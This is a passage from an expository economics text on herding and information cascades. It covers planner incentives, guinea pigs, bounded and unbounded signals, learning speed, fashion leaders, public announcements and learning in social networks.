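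In the simple binary model, suppose that person 3 has seen two adoptions, that a correct decision is worth 1, and that person 3 wins a prize of 0.96 if they reject and person 4 does the same. If person 3 has an ℓ signal, rejecting lowers their expected payoff by 0.4 before counting the prize. There is a 42 percent chance that person 4 also rejects, so the prize is worth slightly more than 0.4 on average, and person 3 rejects. If person 3 has an h signal, rejecting lowers their expected payoff by 0.85 and the prize is worth only 0.32 on average, so person 3 adopts. With the prize, person 3's action therefore reveals their signal, whereas without it they would adopt in both cases.

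Smith and colleagues compare their scheme to the way academics gain from being cited. They also note that a simple payment for the less popular action is enough whenever the planner does not want to reverse the usual meaning of the actions. In this example, a payment of a little over 0.4 for any rejection would be enough, although the planner must know the social belief and the signal accuracy to set it.

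### Guinea pigs

Another way to make people use their own signals is to stop them from seeing anyone else's choice, as Banerjee proposed for the first few people to decide. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) studied a group of such people, called "guinea pigs" in the paper's subtitle. Sgroi asked when forcing some people to decide early is worthwhile for a social planner, and when for a firm whose product may be valuable or worthless. In Sgroi's account, companies run promotions partly to overcome the herd externality and sell more.

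In the simple binary model, suppose that the first 15 people in a line of 100 choose without seeing one another, and everyone else then sees all 15 choices. These 15 guinea pigs make 4.5 mistakes on average, about 1.7 more than if they had watched one another. The other 85 people make about 2.9 mistakes, instead of about 13. The whole line makes 7.4 mistakes, compared with 16.0 under selfish behaviour and 4.9 under the best rule in the table.

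The method does worse than that rule because guinea pigs ignore each other even when they don't need to. If the first eight all have an h, the other seven still choose on their own signals. Smith and colleagues make the same objection to hiding early choices. The planner could do it, but throwing away available information is generally not the best plan. The method's advantage is that it needs no payments and no instructions about how to use a signal.

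Whether a firm benefits from guinea pigs depends on whether its product is good. In this example, guinea pigs raise the chance that late buyers settle on a good product from 84.5 to 96.7 percent and cut the chance that they settle on a worthless one from 15.5 to 3.3 percent. A firm that knew its product was worthless would therefore rather let people watch one another from the start.

### Slow learning without a cascade

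The externality can arise without cascades. In *Learning from Others*, Vives (1997) studied a model in which people can choose any number and always use their private signals to some extent, but still give them too little weight. The textbook chapter *Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) gives the details and builds on results that Vives first published in 1993.

In one version, a new generation of consumers arrives in each period and tries to estimate a product's quality. Each consumer has a private signal about the quality and sees past sales figures, and the higher their estimate, the more they buy. Some other customers buy at random, so sales are only a noisy measure of what the informed consumers know. A consumer's loss is the squared difference between their estimate and the true quality.

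A person's best estimate is a weighted average of the private signal and what the sales figures suggest. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so it is higher for more reliable information. If the private signal has precision $\tau_\varepsilon$ and the public information has precision $\tau_{t-1}$, the weight on the private signal is

$$a_t=\frac{\tau_\varepsilon}{\tau_\varepsilon+\tau_{t-1}}.$$

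When the errors in people's signals are independent, public precision then grows according to

$$\tau_t=\tau_{t-1}+\tau_u\,a_t^2,$$

where $\tau_u$ is higher when there is less noise in the sales figures. As the public information improves, people rely less on their own signals, so each new sales figure adds less. Learning never stops altogether. If public precision stopped growing, people would keep putting the same weight on their signals, and each period would add the same amount of information, so precision would have to grow after all.

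When people see past actions with noise, public precision grows in the long run only in proportion to the cube root of the number of periods. Without noise, it would grow at least in proportion to the number of periods. In Vives's example, a level of precision that takes ten more periods to reach without noise takes about a thousand with it.

The planner in this model minimises the discounted sum of everyone's losses and can tell people only how much weight to put on their own signals. Suppose there are just two generations, which count equally, the initial public information and the private signals each have a precision of 1, and $\tau_u=5$. Selfish people in the first generation put a weight of 0.5 on their signals, while the planner would choose about 0.6. The higher weight raises the first generation's expected loss from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers the second's from 0.31 to 0.26.

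With infinitely many generations, public information is more precise in every period under the planner than when people act selfishly. In Vives's simulations, people under the planner at first put more weight on their private signals than selfish people would, and eventually less, because by then they have much better public information. For one set of values, with δ = 0.95, Vives puts the welfare loss from selfish behaviour at about 25 percent. The loss disappears when private signals are worthless or nearly perfect, and also when public information is noiseless or pure noise.

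Even the planner learns at the cube-root rate in the long run. To learn faster, people would have to keep putting a fixed weight on their own signals even when the public information was far better, and the planner judges that the losses would outweigh the benefits. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' result that the best plan still allows some wrong herds. The planner speeds up early learning, then lets people rely on what the group already knows.

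In the same model, better initial public information can leave later people worse off. Suppose private signals have a precision of 1 and $\tau_u=5$. If the initial public information has a precision of 1, people put a weight of 0.5 on their own signals, and public precision rises to 2.25 after one period. If the initial precision is only 0.1, people put a weight of 0.91 on their own signals, and public precision rises to 4.23. With the lower initial precision, the first generation does much worse but every later one does better, and by the eighth generation the total loss is smaller. Under the planner, better initial information always helps, because the planner does not let people neglect their own signals as much.

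## When the crowd finds the truth, and how quickly

In the simple binary model all signals are equally strong, so a lead of two outweighs any later person's signal. Real signals usually vary in strength. Most diners may have only heard that a restaurant is decent, while a few know someone who works in its kitchen. Whether a crowd eventually finds the truth depends on how strong signals can get, and how fast it does so depends on how often strong signals occur.

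### Weighing the crowd against a private signal

When signals differ in strength, it is easier to work with the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the odds of H against L. It is zero when the two states are equally likely, positive when H is more likely and negative when L is. If π is the social belief in H and s is a person's signal, the social ratio R and the private ratio r are

$$R=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},\qquad r=\log\frac{P(s\mid H)}{P(s\mid L)}.$$

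Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the person's own ratio is R + r. They adopt if the sum is positive and reject if it is negative. With a signal accuracy of 0.7, every signal adds or subtracts 0.85, so counting signals is enough in the simple binary model.

Signals are bounded if r always lies between −M and M for some number M, and unbounded if r can be arbitrarily large in both directions. An unbounded signal can come arbitrarily close to proving which state is true, but it never proves it. These terms describe the strength of the evidence, not the range of the signal itself. In two examples from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the signal is a number s between 0 and 1. If its density is 1/2 + s in state H and 3/2 − s in state L, no value of s favours either state by more than 3 to 1, so the signal is bounded. If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s,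 values of s close to 1 favour H by arbitrarily large ratios, and values close to 0 do the same for L, so the signal is unbounded.

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that with two states, bounded signals leave a permanent chance of a wrong herd, while unbounded signals make it certain that everyone from some point on chooses correctly.

### Why bounded signals can leave a crowd wrong for ever

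Suppose that no private signal can, on its own, justify more than 90 percent confidence in either state, or odds of 9 to 1. Once the social belief in H passes 90 percent, no private signal can outweigh it, so a cascade begins and the social belief stops changing.

The last informative action may have pushed the belief somewhat past 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. But an action can't carry more evidence than the strongest signal behind it, so it multiplies the odds by at most nine, and the social odds never exceed 81 to 1. Even at those odds, a Bayesian observer is wrong one time in 82, so the crowd has at least a 1.2 percent chance of settling permanently on the wrong action. The chance is usually much higher.

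### Why unbounded signals lead to the truth

The argument for unbounded signals works by ruling out every other ending.

The social belief eventually settles down. A rational observer can't expect their confidence in H to rise or fall on average, because they would already have adjusted it. This makes the social belief a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1.

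When private signals are unbounded, the social belief can't settle anywhere short of certainty. If the belief in H stayed at 95 percent, each new person would still have some fixed chance of getting a signal strong enough to make them reject, and that chance would be higher if the true state were L. Each choice would therefore give observers a small clue of about the same quality. Over time, these clues would reveal the true state, so the belief could not stay at 95 percent.

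The observer also cannot become certain of the wrong answer, because beliefs held with 99.9 percent confidence are wrong one time in a thousand, and the chance of error goes to zero as confidence approaches 100 percent.

This shows that beliefs converge to the truth. Dissent also stops eventually, though that doesn't follow from convergence alone. It follows from what Pei (2022), in *The Efficiency of Social Learning*, calls the overturning principle. Someone who rejects during a run of adoptions knows everything an outside observer knows, plus a private signal, and still thinks L more likely. After seeing the rejection, the observer must therefore think L at least as likely as H. If dissent went on forever, the social belief would keep crossing 50 percent and never converge.

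Lecture notes from Ohio State University on *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* work through the unbounded example with densities 2s and 2 − 2s. When right and wrong actions have symmetric payoffs, the social odds of H start at 1 to 1. Each adoption in an unbroken run raises them by two, to 3 to 1, then 5 to 1, and eventually 201 to 1 after a hundred adoptions. If the next person then rejects, the odds become about 2 to 1 in favour of L. That rejection outweighs the hundred adoptions because only very strong evidence could have led anyone to reject.

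### Learning that slows down without stopping

When signals are bounded, a cascade is certain if there are finitely many possible signals. If signals vary continuously, the crowd may instead approach the point where a cascade would begin without ever reaching it, which is called a limit cascade. Every person would still go against the crowd after a strong enough signal, but such signals become so rare that, from some point on, nobody receives one.

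The Ohio State notes also give an example of this. The signal is a number between 0 and 1. In state H every value is equally likely, while in state L low values are more likely than high ones. The private belief, which is the probability someone would assign to H from their signal alone, lies between 40 and 67 percent. With symmetric payoffs, a cascade of adoptions would begin if the social belief in H reached 60 percent, because the strongest evidence for L would then only just balance it.

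| Adoptions so far | Social belief in H | Chance the next person rejects, if H | Chance the next person rejects, if L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 59.95% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Each adoption moves the social belief three quarters of the remaining distance to 60 percent, so it never gets there. The chance of a rejection falls about as fast, and the sum of these chances over an endless line of people is finite, so quite possibly nobody ever rejects again. If somebody does, the social belief drops back to about 50 percent and the process starts over.

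The martingale property also gives the probabilities of the final outcomes. The crowd ends up adopting three times in four if H is true, but rejecting only half the time if L is true. Overall it is right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent for somebody deciding alone. To an observer, a crowd that settles on the wrong action has failed in the same way as in a cascade, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that this outcome is just as fragile.

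### More than two states

When there are only two states, whether the crowd finds the truth depends only on whether signals are bounded or unbounded. If there are more, it also depends on what people are trying to choose.

*Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) describes investors deciding whether to buy an asset that is undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3). Each sees the number of the true state plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Buying gains 1 in state 1, because the price will recover, and in state 3, because the investor can profit while the bubble lasts. It loses 1 in state 2. Not buying earns nothing.

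A very low signal makes state 1 almost certain and a very high one makes state 3 almost certain, but no signal does this for state 2, because it lies between the others. If the three states are equally likely at the start, even the strongest evidence for state 2, a signal of exactly 2, raises its probability only from 33 to 45 percent. That is still less than half, so everybody buys, whatever their signal. If the asset is fairly valued, buying is the wrong choice, and people keep making it indefinitely.

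Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, found a condition on signals and preferences together, called excludability, that prevents this. For any two actions, there must be signals that make the states where one is better arbitrarily likely relative to the states where the other is better. The investor example fails this condition because no signal can make the states that favor not buying arbitrarily likely relative to those that favor buying. With the same bell-curve signals, the condition holds if people choose between aiming at 1 and aiming at 2 and lose the square of the distance between their choice and the true state. Aiming at 1 is then better in low states and aiming at 2 in high states, and a sufficiently extreme signal can make either group of states arbitrarily likely relative to the other.

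The crowd may still learn when excludability fails. Chen shows that adding a third action restores learning in the investor example, whatever the initial probabilities. The crowd needs to tell state 1 from state 3, but both call for the same choice when investors can only buy or not buy. Suppose investors can also sell a small amount, which pays off only in state 3. People with very high signals now sell, and later investors can gradually work out which of states 1 and 3 to rule out. Private signals can then separate state 2 from the one that remains.

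The distribution of the errors also matters. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a fatter upper tail than a bell curve, no signal multiplies the odds of state 3 against state 1 by more than about 7.4. Once investors are confident enough of state 1, no signal can change their minds, and they can wrongly herd on buying from any starting beliefs that give every state some probability.

Chen also found that whether a crowd learns the truth can depend on its starting probabilities, a dependence that never arises with two states and finitely many actions. In one example with three states and two actions, a crowd that initially thinks states 1 and 3 equally likely can herd on the wrong action. If it initially thinks one of them even slightly more likely, it almost always learns the truth, provided it doesn't start in a cascade. But the starting probabilities make no difference when states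 and signals have a natural order, higher signals favour higher states, and each action is best over an unbroken range of states. Learning then depends only on whether signals can provide arbitrarily strong evidence against each action.

### The number of mistakes along the way

Back in the case of two states, unbounded signals guarantee that the number of people who choose wrongly is finite, but not that its average is. Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found exactly when learning is efficient in that stricter sense. Let F(x) be the probability, averaged over the two states, that a person's private belief in H is x or less. If signals treat the two states symmetrically, learning is efficient if and only if

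$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{F(x)}\,dx<\infty.$$

The proof suggests an economic interpretation of the integral, although Pei remarks that none is obvious. Suppose that the state is L and everyone so far has wrongly adopted, so that the social belief in H is 1 − x, with x small. Only a person whose private belief is below x will reject. In state L the probability of such a belief is about 2F(x), so it takes something like 1/(2F(x)) more people before anyone rejects.

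Each further adoption is weak evidence that the person didn't have such a signal, and it shrinks x by about 2xF(x). The run therefore takes about

$$\frac{dx}{2xF(x)}$$

people to pass through a small interval of beliefs of width dx. The probability that a wrong run gets that far is itself proportional to x, because an observer who gives L a probability of x has to be right about it. Multiplying the two cancels the x, which leaves dx/(2F(x)), and adding up the intervals gives the integral. So it measures the average number of people in a wrong run that starts with the first person.

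Later wrong runs don't change this conclusion. After any correct action, there is at least some fixed chance that nobody ever errs again, so the average number of wrong runs is always finite. The average total time spent in wrong runs can therefore be infinite only if the runs themselves are too long. Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) similarly proved in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning* that, for any signals, the probability that the crowd changes its mind more than n times shrinks exponentially in n. When a crowd learns slowly, it is because it gets stuck for a long time, rather than because it keeps going back and forth.

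Take the case where private beliefs are uniform, so that F(x) = x. This is the unbounded example with densities 2s and 2 − 2s. The integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 is infinite, so learning is inefficient. Rosenberg and Vieille's supplement to the paper calculates the wrong runs directly. The probability that the first n people are all wrong is

$$\left(\frac{(2n)!}{2^{2n}(n!)^2}\right)^2\approx\frac{1}{\pi n},$$

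where π is now the number 3.14. The sum of 1/n has no limit, so neither does the average length of a wrong opening run. It grows very slowly, however. Counting only the first hundred people, the average is 1.5, and it rises to 4.5 for a million people and 6.7 for a billion. Nobody would notice this infinity in practice, although public signals would still do much better, since the chance of a mistake would then fall by about a fifth with each additional person.

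Brandl and colleagues point out that if F(x) behaves like x^α near zero, learning is efficient when α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. Uniform beliefs have α = 1, so they are exactly on the border. A smaller α means that strong signals are more common. In a standard example with α = 1/2, about one person in eight has a private signal that alone justifies 99 percent confidence, compared with one in fifty when beliefs are uniform. Rosenberg and Vieille observe that their condition for efficient learning fails in many cases of interest.

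### Why bell-curve signals are so slow

The most natural way to model noisy evidence is as a measurement with bell-curve error and a higher average in state H than in state L. Such signals are unbounded, so the crowd eventually finds the truth. But strong signals are extremely rare. As x approaches zero, F(x) falls faster than any power of x, so the integral is infinite.

The table compares uniform beliefs with bell-curve signals that would make someone deciding alone right 70 percent of the time. It shows how many people in a row, starting with the first, must choose the wrong action before the social belief in that action reaches a given level, and how likely a run of that length is.

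| Social belief in the wrong action | Length of run, uniform beliefs | Probability | Length of run, bell curve | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49 | 1 in 155 | about 4,800 | 1 in 190 |
| 99.9% | 499 | 1 in 1,570 | about 260 million | 1 in 1,900 |

With uniform beliefs, runs ten times as long are a tenth as likely, so each row adds about the same amount to the average. With bell-curve signals, the run in the bottom row is about 50,000 times as long as the one above it but still a tenth as likely. The next person's chance of getting a signal strong enough to break the run is about one in 17,000 at a social belief of 99 percent and one in 1.5 billion at 99.9 percent.

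An exception occurs when the curves have the same average but different spreads. Rosenberg and Vieille consider signals that are centred on zero in both states but more widely scattered in L. An extreme value is then strong evidence for L, and if the variance in L is more than twice the variance in H, the average number of mistakes in state L is finite. But the evidence for H is bounded. If the variance in L is four times that in H, no signal is more than twice as likely in H as in L, so the crowd may reject for ever when it should adopt.

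Hann-Caruthers and colleagues measured the speed of learning by how fast the social log-likelihood ratio grows. If signals are public, it grows in proportion to the number of people. If only actions are visible, it always grows more slowly, because each conforming action gives the observer less information than the one before. How much more slowly depends on the distribution of signals, and for some distributions growth is arbitrarily close to proportional.

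| What people see and how signals vary | Growth of the social ratio | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All signals, of any informative kind | n | finite |
| Only actions, very strong signals common | a power of n | finite |
| Only actions, uniform beliefs | log n | infinite |
| Only actions, bell-curve signals | √(log n) | infinite |
| Only actions, bounded signals | stops | infinite |

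Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also asked how long it takes for mistakes to end and a correct herd to begin. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in an early version of *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, stated that the average time is infinite whenever a correct herd is inevitable and no signal reveals the state outright. Sørensen conjectured the same in a doctoral thesis that year. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues confirmed this for bell-curve signals but disproved it in general, because the average time is finite if the probability of a private log-likelihood ratio beyond x shrinks only like a power of x.

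Rosenberg and Vieille proved that, under mild conditions, learning is efficient when people see only the previous person's action if and only if it is efficient when they see every earlier action. Pei's explanation is that the last action already shows which way the social belief leans, and a person's place in the line indicates roughly how strongly. With uniform beliefs, when people see only the previous action, the nth person is wrong with probability close to 1/n, which adds up to about three mistakes in the first hundred people and twelve in the first million.

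### Finer choices

A crowd can also learn more if each action reveals more of what the person knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues keep the binary signals of the simple model but let people choose among M evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The right answer is 1 in state H and 0 in state L. Each person's loss is the squared distance between their choice and the right answer, so they pick the option closest to their probability of H. If indifferent, they follow their own signal. The table gives the result at p = 0.7. The typical error is the root mean squared distance between the crowd's final choice and the right answer.

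| Number of options | Where the crowd settles | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 or 1, at a lead of two | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1/2, from the first person on | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, at a lead of three | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, at a lead of four | 0.18 |
| 11 | 0 or 1, at a lead of five | 0.12 |

Adding a third option halfway between 0 and 1 makes things worse. With only 0 and 1 available, the first person has to follow their signal, and their average loss is 0.3. The middle option gives a loss of 0.25 whatever the state, so they choose it after either signal. Their choice reveals nothing about their signal, and everyone after them also chooses the middle. With five options, the first person chooses 0.75 or 0.25, depending on their signal. From then on, people can infer each other's signals until one signal leads the other by four.

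When signals are weak, it takes a very large number of options to make any difference. At p = 0.51, going from 3 options to 49 brings no improvement. The first person thinks H is either 51 or 49 percent likely, and with 49 options the closest alternatives to 0.5 are 0.479 and 0.521, so they choose 0.5 either way. As the number of options keeps growing, the crowd's final choice does approach the right answer. But a modest increase may do nothing or do harm, and the scale has to be finest where individual evidence is weakest.

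### Can anyone tell whether signals are bounded?

Whether a crowd is certain to be right eventually or may be wrong forever depends on signals that almost nobody receives. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that no data could distinguish a distribution with extremely rare, extremely strong signals from one that has none, and that a modeller may choose whichever is more convenient. In the bell-curve example, removing every signal that on its own justifies more than 99.9 percent confidence in either state would affect about one person in 1.5 billion. Under the theorem, the crowd could then be wrong forever, but no group of people that has ever existed would behave noticeably differently.

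People watching the crowd can't tell a herd that will last for ever from one that will break after 260 million people. Whether a wrong herd breaks in an actual population depends on how often somebody gets a signal strong enough to overturn the current belief, compared with how many people are still to choose. If such signals come to one person in fifty, a wrong herd in a town of ten thousand won't last long. If they come to one in 17,000, it will probably last until everyone in the town has chosen.

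In many settings the evidence is also coarse. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a friend who says "Yeah" when asked whether a film is worth seeing, and employers who know only whether an applicant finished school. Signals like these, with finitely many possible values, are bounded unless one value settles the matter outright, so we should expect cascades. Even where very strong signals exist, they don't help if getting them takes money or effort, because nobody will seek them out once the crowd seems reliable enough.

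## How a few early or prominent people come to decide for everyone

In the models so far, some people get stronger signals than others, but nobody knows in advance who will get them. In real groups, people often know who is better informed. Diners may know that one of them is a chef, and villagers know which farmer went to agricultural college. When people learn only from each other's actions, a group that knows who its experts are can easily decide worse than one that doesn't, even though this knowledge ought to help.

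### Fashion leaders

In the simple binary model, suppose that everyone's signal is 70 percent accurate except person 1's, which is 70.1 percent accurate, and that everybody knows this. Person 2 then copies person 1 even when their own signal contradicts person 1's action, because person 1's signal is slightly more accurate. This starts a cascade in which the whole group relies on person 1's signal and is right 70.1 percent of the time. When all signals were equally accurate and people tossed a coin to break ties, late deciders were right 75.3 percent of the time.

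Bikhchandani and colleagues use the term "fashion leader" for someone whom others regard as better informed. In 1992, they proved that everyone from the third person on is better off if person 1 is slightly worse informed than the rest instead of slightly better. Suppose person 1's accuracy is 69.9 percent. Person 2 then follows their own signal when it contradicts person 1's choice, as an overconfident person 2 would, and late deciders are right 80.6 percent of the time. If person 1's accuracy were 70.1 percent instead, late deciders' accuracy would be more than ten points lower.

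Making person 1 more accurate doesn't necessarily help later deciders. If person 1 is right more than 70 percent of the time, everyone copies person 1 and is right exactly as often. Late deciders would do better if person 1 were right 69.9 percent of the time than if person 1 were an expert who is right 80 percent of the time.

The sudden jump comes from the binary set-up, in which equally strong signals cancel exactly and the slightest advantage settles every tie. Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that a first person who decides everything is often unrealistic. They expect the first person to have disproportionate but not total influence when signals are richer.

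### The order of speaking

Moving the expert one place back solves much of the problem. If the person with 80 percent accuracy goes second, late deciders are right 85.9 percent of the time, up from 80 percent. The expert follows their own signal in either position, so they are right just as often. Only the person who now goes first does worse, because they can't copy the expert.

The same reasoning applies to a panel of three judges who would be right 65, 70 and 75 percent of the time if each decided alone. Suppose they vote in turn, and each wants only to vote correctly. If the best-informed judge votes first, the other two copy that vote, and the verdict is right 75 percent of the time. If they vote from least to best informed, the first two both reveal their signals. The third joins them if they agree and decides the case if they don't. The majority is then right 78.5 percent of the time,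 the same as if the judges had pooled all their evidence.

According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, and some courts today, such as those of the US Navy, have similar rules. Such a rule would also be useful if junior judges were simply afraid to contradict their seniors, so it doesn't show that anyone was worried about cascades.

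Having people speak in order from least to most accurate only delays a cascade. For everyone to keep using their own signal, each person must be better informed than all the earlier ones combined. If the first person's accuracy is 55 percent, the third needs more than 60 percent, the fourth 69, the fifth 83 and the sixth 96.

Left to themselves, people tend to decide in the harmful order. Suppose people can wait to see what others do but lose something by waiting. Other things equal, the best-informed person gains least from waiting and so decides first. Bikhchandani and colleagues, who make this argument, add that it is hard to see how the reverse order would arise on its own, which may be why courts need a rule for it.

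Anyone trying to change a group's behaviour can also have more effect by influencing the people who decide early. Suppose a health worker can ensure that one villager's signal is correct, without the other villagers knowing. At p = 0.7, doing this for the first person raises the chance of a correct cascade from 75.3 to 96.3 percent. Doing it for the third person raises the chance only to 79.7 percent, because by then a cascade has usually begun. A dishonest seller who secretly gives the first person a misleading signal cuts the chance to 26 percent.

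Bikhchandani and colleagues cite field studies in which outsiders were more successful at bringing about change when they worked through community leaders, who tend to be better informed. These leaders also have authority and can reward those who follow them, so the studies don't show how much of the effect is due to their being better informed.

### When a public announcement does harm

A public announcement made before anyone acts has much the same effect as a fashion leader. Suppose a health authority publishes a finding that is slightly more accurate than one private signal. Everyone, starting with person 1, follows it regardless of their own signal, so their actions reveal none of their private information.

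The table shows how often late deciders are right at p = 0.7, depending on the accuracy of the announcement.

| Accuracy of the announcement | Late deciders are right |
|---|---|
| No announcement, indifferent people toss a coin | 75.3% |
| No announcement, indifferent people follow their own signals | 84.5% |
| 55% | 76.6% |
| 65% | 79.3% |
| 69.9% | 80.6% |
| 70.1% | 70.1% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |

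An announcement weaker than a private signal doesn't start a cascade at once, but it breaks ties, so one person acting in line with it is enough to start one. This helps if people would otherwise break ties by tossing a coin, because the announcement is more accurate than chance. If they would otherwise follow their own signals when tied, it harms late deciders, because a cascade now starts after one action instead of two matching ones. An announcement that everyone follows helps late deciders only if its accuracy is above 75.3 percent when people would otherwise toss a coin, or 84.5 percent when they would follow their own signals.

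A public announcement can make early people worse off too. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with three possible signals in which an announcement that is only 51 percent accurate lowers person 2's expected gain from 0.0425 to 0.0311. An unfavourable announcement leads person 1 to reject after a middling signal as well as after a bad one. Person 2 then learns less from a rejection, and this loss outweighs the little evidence the announcement provides.

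Timing can reverse the effect of an announcement. Once a cascade has begun, actions no longer reveal private information, so an announcement has none to crowd out, and Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that everyone welcomes it. If each private signal is correct with probability p = 0.7, an equally accurate announcement made during a cascade raises the accuracy of late deciders from 75.3 to 83.5 percent.

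Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that health authorities should not always release sketchy findings quickly. Their example is oat bran, which became popular after early reports that it lowered cholesterol, lost its popularity after a contrary study, and then turned out in a third study to be moderately effective. Compelling evidence, such as the evidence on smoking, is likely to benefit everyone whenever it appears.

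### Harm from the wish to coordinate

Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) makes a better-known argument against public information, one that doesn't involve cascades. In its model, everyone acts at the same time, so nobody can learn from anyone else's action. Each person wants their action to be close to both the true state of the economy and what other people do. Because everyone sees the same public signal, it helps people predict each other's behaviour as well as the state of the economy, and they give it too much weight.

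Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each private signal, and r the importance of matching others, between 0 and 1. Each person's weight on the public signal is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-r)\beta}.$$

When private signals are eight times as precise as the public one, people who care only about the economy (r = 0) give the public signal a weight of one ninth, which reflects its relative precision. With r = 3/4, they give it one third. In this model, one person's gain from matching others is always someone else's loss, so average welfare depends only on how far people's actions are from the truth. If the precision of private signals, β, is 1, the average squared error with r = 3/4 is 1 without the public signal and 1.33 with it. If people had no wish to match one another, the public signal would reduce the error to 0.89.

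The result attracted attention as an argument against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment with the same main title, replied that the harm almost never arises for reasonable values. More precise public information reduces welfare only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}<(2r-1)(1-r),$$

and the right-hand side is never above 1/8. The public signal must therefore be more than eight times as noisy as a private one, and people must care more about matching each other than about the economy. Svensson considers this very unlikely, since central banks spend far more on analysing the economy than any private forecaster does. Even if the two signals are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it.

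In their published reply, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted that the comment had opened a debate about how much the result matters in practice. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, sided with Morris and Shin. They found that the case against disclosure is considerably stronger when the central bank can influence the economy directly through its policy as well as through its announcements.

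Svensson's reply doesn't settle the question for cascades. There, the harm comes from the information externality and is greatest when the announcement is about as accurate as a private signal.

### Royal families

When people act in a line and see all earlier actions, the first few are influential because they act early, but in a social network people can be influential because many others watch them. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) studies people who choose repeatedly and see the results of their own and their neighbours' choices. Its best-known example has a "Royal Family", a small group whom everyone observes.

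Suppose infinitely many farmers live along a road, and each sees the harvests of their neighbors on either side. All of them also see the harvests of the same five royals. The old crop does well in half of all years. The new crop does well in 60 percent of years if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse. It is in fact better, and everyone starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance of this, so they all plant it in the first year.

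There is about a 1 percent chance that all five royals have a bad harvest. Each farmer then sees five bad harvests on the royal estates and at most three good ones nearby. Even with three good ones, the probability that the new crop is better falls from 60 to 40 percent, so everybody goes back to the old crop. Harvests of the old crop give no information about the new one, so nobody ever tries it again. Along the rest of the road, 60 percent of the infinitely many trials went well, but no farmer saw more than a few of them.

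Bala and Goyal show that without the royals, the farmers are certain to settle on the better crop. A farmer whose neighbourhood is lucky enough may keep planting the better crop forever. If each farmer has a 5 percent chance of this, the chance that it happens to none of a hundred farmers with separate neighbourhoods is only 0.6 percent, and with infinitely many farmers it is zero. The farmer's neighbours see the good results and switch, and then their neighbours do too. In this example, the group is worse off when everyone has more to observe.

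The farmers can also escape the royals' influence if their initial opinions differ widely. If there is always someone confident enough in the new crop to keep planting it even when the royals have bad luck with it, the others can eventually learn from that person's harvests.

These farmers aren't fully rational. They use Bayes' rule to learn from the harvests they see, but they ignore what a neighbour's choice implies about harvests they can't see, and they never plant a crop just to learn more about it. Bala and Goyal made these assumptions to keep the model tractable, so their example doesn't show whether fully rational people would get stuck in the same way.

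### Networks without anyone too prominent

A few people can come to decide for everyone even when everyone is fully rational. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2015) studies patient people who repeatedly choose between two actions. Each person receives one private signal at the start, and sees their neighbours' actions but not the results.

They proved that everyone eventually settles on the correct action if the network is infinite and connected and meets two conditions, which they call egalitarian:

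- Nobody observes more than some fixed number of people.
- If one person observes another, information can travel back from the first to the second in at most some fixed number of steps.

In large finite networks, everyone learns the truth with high probability if signals vary continuously, so that nobody is ever exactly indifferent. This holds even when signals are weak and bounded, whereas in a line where people act once, bounded signals leave a permanent risk that people herd on the wrong choice.

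The argument is easiest to follow on an endless grid where everyone observes four neighbours and follows the same rule. Rational people who observe each other forever can't keep disagreeing unless they are indifferent between the actions, so they all end up choosing the same one. Since every position on the grid looks the same, there is some date by which any given person has almost certainly settled on an action.

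Two people may be so far apart that no piece of information has reached both of them by that date. Their actions are then independent given the true state, yet they almost certainly agree. If each adopted with 75 percent probability, they would disagree 37.5 percent of the time. For them to disagree only 1 percent of the time, each must take one particular action about 99.5 percent of the time. The state therefore almost fully determines what they do, and because signals are informative, that action is the correct one.

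The two conditions extend this argument to less regular networks. They ensure that the network looks roughly the same from every position, or at least that it has only finitely many kinds of position. Without them, some people might take longer and longer to settle, which would make the argument fail.

A network with a royal family breaks the second condition. Suppose the public observe the royals and their own next-door neighbours. The royals observe each other, and only one of them observes a single member of the public. The royals' first actions then outweigh everything else that people know, and the public ignore their own signals from the second round on. If all the royals had misleading signals, everybody is wrong forever. With ten royals whose signals each mislead a quarter of the time, the chance of this is only about one in a million, but it is the same however large the public is.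 Mossel and colleagues prove the result in a supplement to their paper, for families large enough that nobody wants to deviate from this behaviour.

Their other example, the "mad king", breaks the first condition. The king observes all the people, but each of them observes only the king. The king also learns from a court and, through a regent, from a large bureaucracy. The king threatens to repeat one action forever, and so reveal nothing, if any of the people take that action in the first two rounds. Patient people comply because they want to learn what the king will find out, so their own signals stay hidden. Impatient people would ignore the threat and act on their signals, and the group would learn the truth. This example is weaker than the royal family example because Mossel and colleagues could not show that the king would carry out the threat, and they suspect that the king would not.

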